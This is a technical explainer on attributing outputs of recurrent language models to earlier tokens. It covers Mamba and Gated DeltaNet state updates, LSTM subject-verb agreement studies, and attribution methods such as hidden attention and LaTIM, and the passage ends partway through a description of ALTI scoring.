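# Tracing how information moves through time in recurrent language models

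## How a recurrent language model carries a token forward

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. To write a sentence, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most language models in use are transformers, which store a separate record of every earlier token and compute with all the records at each step. Recurrent language models instead carry forward a fixed-size set of numbers, called the recurrent state, and update it once per token. Information from page one can affect predictions on page two hundred only through that state.

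Tracing information through time means finding which earlier tokens shaped a given output, and by what route. In a transformer, an investigator can start from the stored record of each token, but a recurrent model has only its state, where the traces of all the tokens so far are added together. The methods for separating these traces all start from the arithmetic of the state update, which is simple enough to do by hand.

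### From token to prediction

Much of the research in this field concerns Mamba, the recurrent architecture that Gu and Dao introduced in *Mamba* (2023). *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the simplest version of the path from input to output, in a Mamba model whose vocabulary has only two tokens, 0 and 1. A lookup table turns the current token into a vector called an embedding. A Mamba layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at that position alone. Finally, a linear map produces one score per vocabulary item, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

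Practical models stack many layers. The 370-million-parameter Mamba that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* has 48. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of the layers' outputs. Because the outputs are added, a researcher can delete or replace one layer's contribution and leave the others in place. Most of the computation stays within one position, and the few components that move information between positions are the ones that matter for tracing.

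In a transformer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At every position, an attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores the current query against the keys of all positions so far, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. During generation, the software therefore stores the key and value of every earlier token in the KV cache, which grows with the text. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 64 KiB of cache per token and a maximum context of 262,144 tokens for a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, so the cache takes up 16 GiB when the context is full.

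A recurrent layer's state stays the same size however many tokens it reads. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, splits each layer into heads, copies of the mechanism that each work on a slice of the vector. A head whose state is 64 by 128 holds 8,192 numbers, whether it has read ten tokens or a million. According to Gu and Dao, attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context, while a recurrent model is efficient but only as effective as its compression. A recurrent model is also harder to investigate, because its state has no separate entry for token 500 that one could inspect, delete or overwrite, as one can in attention's KV cache.

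### The update, written out

In the modern recurrent models that concern most of this field, a layer computes its new state and its output as follows:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at position t, h_t is the state after that position, and y_t is the output. The transition factor A_t multiplies the old state to set how much of it is kept. B_t sets how the layer writes the new input into the state, and C_t sets how it reads an output from the state. A_t, B_t and C_t may each be a number, a vector or a matrix, depending on the model.

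Starting from an empty state and substituting each line into the next gives

h_1 = B_1 x_1

h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

and the pattern continues. The output at position t is a sum with one term for each position up to t, and the term for position s is

C_t (A_t A_(t−1) ... A_(s+1)) B_s x_s

The expression reads from right to left. The layer writes input s into the state, each later position multiplies that contribution by its own transition factor, and the readout at t reads what remains. For s = t the product in the middle is empty and the term is just C_t B_t x_t. Token 500's contribution to the state can therefore be separated out, provided one has kept the coefficients from every step and multiplies them.

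Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, derive the same sum and arrange its weights in a matrix, with a row for each output position and a column for each input position. The matrix looks much like a table of attention weights, and Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, call it hidden attention. But nothing in Mamba forces the weights to sum to one, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Demystify Mamba in Vision*. The weights can also be negative. A weight of 0.3 is therefore not "30% of the attention", and its size means little until one multiplies it by the input it applies to.

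The unrolling works because the update is linear in the state. The layer computes A_t, B_t and C_t from its current input, without using h_(t−1). Older recurrent networks lack this property. In an LSTM (long short-term memory, the standard recurrent design before transformers), the gates also depend on the previous hidden state. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out that designers removed that dependence so that training could process all positions of a sequence in parallel. The decomposition is a side effect of that change.

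The sum is this simple only for a single run, however, because its coefficients depend on the input. Gu and Dao made this dependence, which they call selection, central to their design. On a test in which a model must copy certain tokens and ignore filler scattered at random between them, a model with fixed coefficients got 18.3% right, while the same architecture with input-dependent coefficients got 97.0%. But because the coefficients change with the input, we can't tell for certain from one run's weights what the output would have been if token 500 had been a different word. In a middle layer, x_s is also a vector that earlier layers have already mixed with information from other positions, so it can't be treated as the word at position s. The sum divides one layer's output among positions, and an experiment is needed to determine whether it also divides that output among words.

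### What the transition factor looks like

The models differ mostly in what kind of object A_t is.

In the original Mamba (Mamba-1 from here on), the transition matrix is diagonal. A layer runs many channels in parallel, each with a small state of N numbers, and each number has its own decay factor. The numbers do not mix. For example, the third number after token 10 depends only on the third number after token 9 and the new input. Each decay factor is exp(Δ_t A), where Δ_t is a step size that the layer computes for each channel from the current input. Because A is a learned negative number, the factor always lies between 0 and 1.

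The step size also scales the write. With A = −1, a step of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old number and writes the new input at strength 0.1; a step of 2 keeps about 14% and writes at strength 2. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) put it plainly in *Mamba-3*: a larger step forgets faster and gives the current token more weight. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, call the arrangement complementary gating and contrast it with designs such as gated linear attention, where the two strengths vary independently. In the simplest case, with a single number as the state, Gu and Dao show that the update becomes

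h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

with g_t between 0 and 1, so that whatever fraction comes in, the same fraction goes out. (The exact balance belongs to the formula in their paper. The released code, as Lahoti and colleagues observe, uses a simpler approximation for the write, and anyone who recomputes contributions from a real model has to follow the code.)

In Mamba-2, Dao and Gu simplify the transition further by replacing the diagonal matrix with one number per head, so everything in a head's state shrinks by the same proportion at each token. This makes the model somewhat less expressive but considerably faster to train. It also makes tracing much easier, because the product of the numbers from s+1 to t is the fraction of token s's write that remains at token t, and this fraction is the same for every entry in the head's state.

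Uniform shrinkage is also crude. To get rid of one stale item, the layer must weaken all the others as much. Gated DeltaNet, the design of Yang and colleagues, adds a way of erasing selectively. Its state is a matrix S that works as a lookup table, in which keys serve as addresses and values as contents. In the notation of Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, the update is

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

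where k_t and v_t are the key and value of the current token, I is the identity matrix, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1. The transition factor is everything in front of S_(t−1): a decay times the identity minus the key's outer product with itself. Suppose the key has length one and β_t = 1. Then the bracket removes whatever the state held at the address k_t, and the last term puts v_t there instead. With β_t = 0 nothing happens at that address. The decay α_t, meanwhile, shrinks the whole table, as in Mamba-2. The unrolled formula still holds, with the query as the readout, but the product in the middle is now a true matrix product. How much of token s survives depends on which later keys happened to point in the same direction as its own, and no single number sums that up.

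Yang and colleagues tested how much these choices affect retrieval. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and asked each to return a value hidden in filler text. With 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, a DeltaNet (selective erasure, no decay) found the value 98.8% of the time, Mamba-2 only 30.4%, and Gated DeltaNet 91.8%. The ranking changed when the filler was real essays. At 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet fell to 18.6%, while Mamba-2 reached 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. At 8,000 tokens, even Gated DeltaNet found the value only 29.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that decay loses the hidden item when there is little else worth storing, and that without decay, the many items stored from an essay overlap in the state and become hard to tell apart. The scores fit this explanation well, but they do not directly measure what was in the state.

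Newer variants keep the same basic structure. Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot, gives each key channel its own decay in place of the single α_t. Mamba-3 writes each input twice, first at its own position and then at the next with a different coefficient, so a token's contribution becomes the sum of two terms. It also rotates the keys by an amount that depends on the input, which helps the model track properties such as whether a count is odd or even.

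### Inside a Mamba block

The recurrence is one part of the Mamba block, and the other parts affect what one can conclude from the recurrence. In Mamba-1, the parts run in the following order.

1. A linear projection maps the vector from the residual stream to a wider one, twice as wide in Gu and Dao's models. A parallel projection makes a second copy for use in step 5.
2. A short convolution mixes each position with the few just before it. In the model that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied, the filter covers the current position and the three preceding ones, with separate weights for every channel.
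3. The SiLU function, x times the sigmoid of x, bends the result. It leaves large positive values almost as they are and pushes large negative ones towards zero.
4. The selective scan runs the recurrence. The layer computes B_t, C_t and Δ_t from the output of step 3, updates the state and reads it. A shortcut adds a multiple of the current input directly to the scan's output, past the state.
5. The gate multiplies this output, entry by entry, by the SiLU of the second copy from step 1.
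6. An output projection maps the product back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds it there.

*Transformers to SSMs* (2024) explains that Mamba-2 computes the recurrence's coefficients in parallel with the first projection instead of after the convolution, and adds a normalisation layer before the output projection. Gated DeltaNet also passes its queries, keys and values through a short convolution and SiLU, and gates its output.

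Only steps 2 and 4 connect different positions. The convolution reaches back at most three tokens, but it comes before the scan, so a name at position 10 may enter the state as part of the write at position 11, 12 or 13. An analysis of only position 10's contribution would then miss it. (Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 can do without the short convolution, so this complication may not last.) The gate causes less trouble because it multiplies all the contributions to a given output by the same values. The projection after it is linear, so a sum over positions before step 5 is still a sum over positions after step 6. A normalisation layer complicates this slightly because it divides by a quantity that depends on the total; the usual solution is to treat that divisor as a constant.

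### Hybrid models

Few of the large recurrent models now in use are purely recurrent. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some attention layers because, as the retrieval scores suggest, a fixed-size state is bad at exact lookup over long texts. As Raschka explains in *hybrid attention*, the attention layers give the model periodic access to individual cached tokens, while the recurrent layers handle most of the sequence more efficiently. Raschka finds the ratio of recurrent to attention layers more informative than the label "hybrid", which seems right, since the ratio indicates how much information can pass between tokens without going through the state.

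A common choice is to use three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet blocks followed by one attention block. The Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 use Gated DeltaNet in 75% of their layers, according to Marie (2026) in *Qwen3.5 Medium Models*. Qwen3.8-27B has 48 DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers. The largest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which Kimi describes as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention. Moonshot's launch text, carried in *Kimi K3开放日* by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, also gives a 3:1 ratio. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls the model essentially a scaled-up production version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear. Nvidia and Tencent have also built large hybrids.

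In a hybrid model, a token can reach a later output through both the recurrent state and the KV cache, but these routes are not fully separate. The attention layer computes its key and value for token 500 from a residual stream that recurrent layers have already modified, so the cache entry for token 500 can contain traces of tokens 1 to 499.

### Three tokens and one number

In this example, a layer's state is a single number and its readout coefficient is 1. The inputs are 2, 1 and 3, and their write coefficients are 1, 0.2 and 1. The transition factors are 0.9 at token 2 and 0.5 at token 3. These values are made up, but none would be unusual for a real channel.

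| Token | Input | Write coefficient | Transition factor | State afterwards | Share of the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | none | 2.0 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2.0 + 3 = 4.0 | 3.0 |

The output, 4.0, is the exact sum of 0.9 from token 1, 0.1 from token 2 and 3 from token 3.

If the layer skips token 2, using a transition factor of 1 and a write of 0, the state stays at 2.0. Token 3 then halves the state and adds 3, so the output is again 4.0. The output doesn't change because token 2, when it is included, shrinks what token 1 left in the state from 2.0 to 1.8 and adds 0.2. Without token 2, token 1 contributes 1.0 to the output instead of 0.9.

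The cancellation is exact only because of the numbers chosen. What lies behind it is general. If the later coefficients stay as they are, skipping token s removes from the output

C_t (A_t ... A_(s+1)) [B_s x_s − (1 − A_s) h_(s−1)]

The first term in the square brackets is what the token wrote, and it gives the token's share. The second is what the token erased, which the share excludes. The share and the token's net effect on the output can therefore have opposite signs. With a write coefficient of 0.1 at token 2, for example, the token's share is 0.05, but the output is 3.95 with the token and 4.0 without it.

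This is not rare under complementary gating. In Gu and Dao's one-number formula, the square bracket becomes g_s (x_s − h_(s−1)), so a token whose input equals the current state changes nothing, however large a share the sum assigns to it. Gated DeltaNet gives another example. Suppose that a document states the same fact twice and that both mentions produce the same key, of length one, and the same value, with β = 1 and no decay. The second mention erases the first and writes an identical copy, so it receives the whole share and the first receives none. Yet skipping either mention leaves the output unchanged, because the other still writes the same copy. Real keys vary with context, so the effect will be less exact in practice, but real documents often repeat information.

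The word attribution can mean either the share of an output that consists of what the layer wrote at token s, or the effect on the output of changing token s or something the layer computed from it. A share describes a single run, whereas an effect depends on which alternative that run is compared with. In the example, skipping token 2 changes nothing, but setting its write to zero and leaving its transition factor at 0.9 lowers the output to 3.9, a drop equal to token 2's share. Replacing the word would alter both coefficients, and in a deeper model it would also alter the inputs to every later layer. Researchers call an attribution faithful to the degree that it predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input, so shares have to be tested against such changes.

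### Decompose, intervene, read

The methods fall into three families. In decomposition, the researcher runs the model once, records the coefficients and splits an output into one term per earlier token, as hidden attention does. This takes little compute and is exact for a single layer, but it doesn't detect erasure, as the example shows.

Researchers can test causal effects by changing something inside the model and measuring how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from another run, knockout cuts the link between two positions at chosen layers, and a state swap replaces the recurrent state with one computed from a different prompt. These interventions give direct causal evidence, but only about the specific change made, and a value the model would never produce on its own can cause behaviour it would never otherwise show.

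Reading means inspecting the model's internal values without summing or changing them. One can examine the transition factors for signs of erasure, or use a lens, which maps an internal vector to a ranking of vocabulary words. Reading can reveal content that no one thought to test for, but it does not establish that the model uses that content. For example, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plotted how closely each token's write resembled the states at later positions, to see how long the write persisted. They warned against relying on the plots, since resemblance does not establish causation, and used patching to test what the plots suggested.

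## Subject–verb agreement in LSTM language models

The methods for tracing information through Mamba grew out of research on LSTMs, much of it on subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A model that predicts "are" must have carried the subject's number (singular or plural) past a noun with a different number. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) made this a test for LSTMs in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. In the usual version, the model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The test suits tracing because the researcher knows beforehand which token supplies the information, when the model needs it and which words could interfere.

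Most of the studies below examine the same English model, which Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues introduced in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). It has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

### The cell and its gates

Each LSTM unit carries two numbers forward, a cell value c and an output h, which together make up its part of the recurrent state. At each token the unit computes

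c_t = f_t c_(t−1) + i_t c̃_t

h_t = o_t tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t is the transition factor. The input gate i_t sets how much of the new candidate value c̃_t the unit adds to the cell, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. All three gates lie between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

The first line has the same form as Mamba's update, but the coefficients come from somewhere else. The forget gate is

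f_t = σ(W x_t + V h_(t−1) + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, W and V are learned weights and b is a learned constant. The other gates and the candidate have the same form, with tanh in place of σ for the candidate. So what a unit keeps at word six depends on the outputs of every unit in its layer at word five.

### Two units out of 1,300

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used ablation to look for the units that carry grammatical number. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, reran the agreement test, and repeated this for each of the 1,300 units. The test sentences, such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", followed fixed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

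When a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, removing either of two second-layer units, 776 or 988, could reduce the model's accuracy at choosing the right verb to about chance. No other single unit consistently had this effect. With a plural subject and a singular noun in between, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%. With a singular subject and a plural noun in between, removing unit 988 reduced it from 87.2% to 54.2%. Removing unit 776 did little harm when the subject was singular, and removing 988 did little harm when it was plural.

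The gate traces show that when a subject of the right number arrives, the unit's forget gate drops, clearing the old cell value, and its input gate opens. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so the cell value barely changes while the model processes "near the car". Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The only exception to this pattern is that the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject, which Lakretz and colleagues speculate helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

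To find what holds the number units' gates in position, the researchers trained a regression to predict how deeply each word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure from the activity of the network's units, then examined the units it relied on most. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when another clause intervenes. It has strongly positive connections to the forget gates of number units 776 and 988 and strongly negative connections to their input gates, as needed to keep the old value and block new ones. The evidence for this role is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Ablating the whole group of structure-tracking units lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, but the evidence for 1150 in particular is limited to its timing and weights.

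Removing unit 776 or 988 made almost no difference in easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". The model also stores number in other units, which switch to the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these, and when they removed all ten, accuracy on the easy sentences fell too. Ablating units one at a time therefore misses a unit that carries information when other units can substitute for it. This limitation also applies to ablation in newer models.

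Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the experiment on 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, removing the two most important units reduced average accuracy to chance. Removing more lowered it to about 10%, meaning the damaged models nearly always chose the singular. In 19 of the 20 models, the top unit showed the same gate pattern as in English.

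If so few units carry number over a distance, the model should fail when it has to carry the numbers of two subjects at once, as in "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The original Italian model kept the outer subject's number through to "knows", but when the two subjects differed in number, it got the inner verb wrong more than half the time. Human readers also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance. This supports the account better than another ablation would have, because the prediction concerns undamaged models on new sentences.

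Subject–verb agreement is still a standard case study in work on transformers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that a sparse circuit captures most of the agreement behaviour of Pythia-1b. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces grammatical number through Pythia, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

### Correcting the state in mid-sentence

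Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, started with probes instead of ablation. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. They trained theirs to predict from the LSTM's state whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. Using the second layer's cell values, the probes were right 91% of the time when the LSTM went on to choose the correct verb, and 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one.

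They then trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at every other position. Probes trained at positions between the subject and the verb worked at the other positions in between. Probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly, so the model seems to encode number differently at those two words. A probe may therefore fail at a position because number is encoded differently there than where the probe was trained. In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any competing noun had appeared.

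The researchers used that finding to choose where to intervene. They ran the LSTM up to and including the subject, stopped it, and applied probes to the cell values and outputs of both layers. They compared each probe's prediction with the correct answer and computed the gradient of the error, which shows how to change each activation to reduce the error. They then adjusted the activations slightly in that direction and let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence without further intervention.

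In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unaltered model scored the wrong verb, "suggest", slightly higher than "suggests" (−5.70 versus −5.75, where higher means likelier). After the correction, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, while the scores of the words in between moved by less than 0.03. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type.

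Giulianelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes found features the LSTM uses, and they are right, since a change along an unused direction would not have altered the verb. The size of the effect is less certain, because the first gain amounts to about three of 41 natural sentences and the second to about 18 of 369 nonsense sentences. The procedure also needs the correct answer in advance, so it can test causation but can't serve as a way to repair a model. Researchers later studying Mamba instead patched in states from a second run, which requires no probe.

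### Splitting the state by word

An LSTM's cell state can be unrolled just as Mamba's state can. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) writes the final cell value as a sum over words, where each term is the value added to the cell at that word multiplied by all the later forget gates. The sum is exact, but assigning each term to a single word is doubtful. The term for word six contains the input gate i_6 and the candidate value c̃_6, which the layer computes partly from h_5, and h_5 depends on words one to five. Some of what the sum assigns to word six therefore came from earlier words through the same layer.

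Contextual decomposition, from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tries to follow those earlier words as well. The researcher picks a word or phrase, and the method splits every cell value and output into a part β that is due to the phrase and a remainder γ. The split proceeds token by token:

1. Inside each gate, σ acts on a sum of contributions from the current word, from the β and γ of the previous output, and from the constant b. The method rewrites the gate as a sum with one term for each contribution.
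2. It multiplies out f_t c_(t−1) and i_t c̃_t, which yields many small products.
3. Products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a constant, go into the new β. All others, including those that mix the phrase with other words, go into γ.
4. After the last token, it multiplies β by the output weights, which gives the phrase's contribution to each output score.

Murdoch and colleagues tried contextual decomposition on LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas the four methods they compared it with gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score.

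Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, applied the method to subject–verb agreement and changed step 3. The words between subject and verb help determine when the subject's number reaches the output, so they counted a product as part of the phrase's contribution if the phrase supplied the content and other words supplied only the gate. They also separated out the constants, which are the same for every sentence. The table gives the percentage of verbs predicted correctly from only one part of the decomposition.

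| Subject, noun in between | Full model | Subject's part | Constants' part | Subject's part without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The constants alone favour the singular almost every time. The singular is the model's default, and the model needs evidence from a plural subject to predict a plural verb. Frequency does not explain this, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text. The damaged Italian models also fell back on the singular, which supports the same conclusion. A default should need a unit to carry it only when something competes with it. This fits the results for unit 988, which carries the singular, because ablating it did the most damage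 when a competing plural noun came between the subject and the verb.

Because of the default, part of a prediction may not come from any input token. An attribution method that divides the whole output among the tokens must still assign that part to some token.

### Why the split is a choice

Step 1 has no unique solution. Suppose two words contribute 1 and 2 to the input of a tanh, whose output is tanh(3) = 0.995. Adding the first word before the second raises the output from 0 to 0.762, so the first word's share is 0.762. Adding it after the second raises the output from 0.964 to 0.995, so its share is 0.031. Contextual decomposition averages the word's share over all orders, which gives 0.396. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff. It treats the words evenly, but nothing in the network makes it the only correct way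 to divide the output.

Murdoch and colleagues departed from it. They always placed the constant first because this improved their results, and they left the output gate whole because splitting it did not. Jumelet and colleagues discovered only after peer review how much the placement of the constant mattered. For singular subjects with a plural noun in between, the value in the last column of the table is 60.5 when the average covers every order and 14.3 when the constant always comes first. Their conclusion about the singular default still held, but the two methods give very different estimates of how much of a prediction the subject accounts for.

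Step 3 requires another choice, because a product has no natural division between its factors. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares four rules for sharing credit between a gate and the signal it multiplies: all to the signal, equal halves, and two kinds of proportional division. It defends the first by arguing that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. Under this rule, words that only keep unit 776's gates shut receive no credit, which seems reasonable, but the model would get the verb wrong without those words. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on contextual decomposition, accepts that the method only approximates a word's effect.

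Plausible scores are not enough to show which rule is right. Murdoch and colleagues compared their word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier and found a correlation of 0.76 on film reviews, against 0.72 for the next best method. This correlation measures agreement with the classifier's coefficients and doesn't test how the LSTM behaves when a word changes.

### What linear recurrence removed

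The feedback from h into the gates hindered both fast training and clean attribution. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, replaced it with a quantity the network can compute linearly. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, went further and removed the previous state from the gates and the candidate, which leaves an update of the same kind as Mamba's.

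An LSTM can predict text nearly as well when its gates and candidate use only the current input. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested this using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a standard set of news text, a large LSTM scored 78.8, a version with these restricted gates and candidate scored 82.9, and one with no gates scored 126.1. Most of the LSTM's advantage on that task seems to come from the gated sum, the part that is easy to unroll.

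If a layer's gates do not receive its previous output, researchers can separate the contribution of word six from that of the earlier words in the same layer without splitting a sigmoid. This is why they could later split Mamba's output by token without averaging over orderings of the terms. Martin and Cundy note that such a network's nonlinear depth is its number of layers, not the length of the text. A signal like that of unit 1150, which reaches the number units through their own layer's previous output, would have to come from a lower layer.

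Mamba still requires a choice about how to divide credit for a product between the gate and the signal. Unrolling it with the coefficients of a single run gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. In an agreement sentence, the words that keep the subject's number from being overwritten would get no credit for this.

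## Copying and translation: splitting Mamba's output by token

Because Mamba's recurrence unrolls into a sum, a researcher can split a layer's output by token without the averaging over orders that LSTMs required. Since 2024, several groups have built attribution methods on this property. These methods differ in how much of the Mamba block they cover and how they turn a token's contribution vector into a score. Copying and translation are convenient tests because the researcher knows roughly which earlier token each output token should come from.

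### Hidden attention, one matrix per channel

Ali and colleagues start from the weight that the unrolled recurrence gives to position s in the output at position t. In Mamba-1, this weight is a sum over the N numbers in a channel's state:

α_(t,s) = Σ_n C_t[n] · exp(A[n] (Δ_(s+1) + ... + Δ_t)) · Δ_s b_s[n]

Here b_s is a linear projection of the input at s, and multiplying it by the step size Δ_s gives the write coefficient. The middle factor is the product of all the transition factors after s, written as one exponential.

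The formula resembles attention, with C_t acting as a query, Δ_s b_s as a key, and the exponential as a decay between them. In attention, the score of a query against a key does not depend on the tokens in between, although the softmax makes the weights of all the tokens sum to 1. In Mamba, every token between s and t lowers the weight by an amount set by its step size. With A = −1, three intervening tokens with steps of 0.1 leave 74% of the weight.

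Each channel has its own matrix of these weights. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba, which has 384 channels per layer, with a transformer of similar size, which has three attention heads. Counting the N terms of each channel separately, they find that the Mamba has about 100N times as many matrices. A 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 language model, with 48 layers of 2,048 channels each, has 98,304 matrices even after summing over n. These matrices are not independent, since all the channels in a layer share the same b and C and differ only in A and the step sizes, but there are still too many to inspect one by one.

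To get a single map, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels within each layer, add the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the results across layers. They also offer a version that uses gradients to give more weight to what matters for a particular output. The averaging is the weak point, because a weight of 0.5 in one channel cancels a weight of −0.5 in another, even though both channels carry information from s to t. The average also leaves out how large the inputs are and whether the rest of the block amplifies a channel or shuts it off.

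### Carrying a contribution through the block

Hidden attention describes only the selective scan, leaving out the short convolution, the SiLU function after it, the gate and the output projection. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) adds the first three. It writes the convolution as a matrix M, the scan as the hidden-attention matrix α and the gate as a diagonal matrix W. SiLU multiplies its input by sigmoid values, which the paper puts in another diagonal matrix, Z. The block then becomes the product W α Z M applied to the input.

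They measured what each part adds by using the maps to pick out the main object in a photograph. The score was the overlap between the selected region and the true one, as a percentage of their combined area. The full product scored 62.5. It scored 62.4 without SiLU, 55.8 without the gate and 50.6 without the convolution, while the scan alone scored 53.2. For language models, the gain over plain hidden attention was smaller, at about 2% on one perturbation test and 10 to 13% on another, both using a set of school science questions. The convolution clearly matters for images, but the photograph test doesn't measure how much it matters for text.

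Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, go all the way to the block's output. Their method, LaTIM, produces for every pair of positions the vector T_t(s), the part of the block's output at t that comes from its input at s. The derivation follows the order of the block:

1. The convolution is linear, so its output at position p is a sum of pieces, one from each token in its window. Call the piece that token s supplies u_(p←s).
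2. SiLU acts on the whole sum. To keep the pieces separate, LaTIM applies some function f to each piece and treats the results as if they added up to the true value.
3. The scan multiplies whatever sits at position p by the weight M_(t,p), which holds the hidden-attention weights of all channels, plus the shortcut past the state when p = t.
4. The gate at t multiplies everything by the same vector z_t, and the output projection W_o is linear.

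With a convolution that covers four positions, this gives

T_t(s) = W_o [ z_t ⊙ ( M_(t,s) f(u_(s←s)) + M_(t,s+1) f(u_(s+1←s)) + M_(t,s+2) f(u_(s+2←s)) + M_(t,s+3) f(u_(s+3←s)) ) ]

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and terms beyond position t drop out. Token s thus gets credit for what it put into the writes at the three following positions, which hidden attention assigns to those positions instead. In Mamba-2, LaTIM treats the normalisation layer's divisor as a constant.

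The split stops being exact at step 2. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to the same convolution output. The true result is SiLU(1) = 0.73, but applying SiLU to each piece gives 2.86 and −0.24, which add up to 2.62. Pitorro and Treviso tried several choices of f, including polynomial approximations of SiLU around zero, and found that SiLU itself gave the smallest error in every layer.

The treatment that Wolf and colleagues use has no such error. It holds the sigmoid of the total, 0.73, fixed as a multiplier, just as all these methods hold the gate and the transition factors fixed. The pieces become 2.19 and −1.46, which add up to exactly 0.73. However, the multiplier depends on both tokens, and the method attributes it to neither. Additivity in Mamba therefore breaks only if each piece must depend on its own token alone.

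### Three ways to score a contribution

T_t(s) has a thousand or more entries, and LaTIM offers three ways of reducing it to a number.

The norm score is the length of the vector, ‖T_t(s)‖. It measures how much token s contributed, whatever the other tokens did.

ALTI (aggregation of layer-wise token-to-token interactions) comes from research on transformers and measures how much closer the contribution brings the sum to the actual output. With ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute values, the score is proportional to

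max(0, ‖y_t‖₁ − ‖y_t − T_t(s)‖₁)

scaled so that the scores at each position add up to one.

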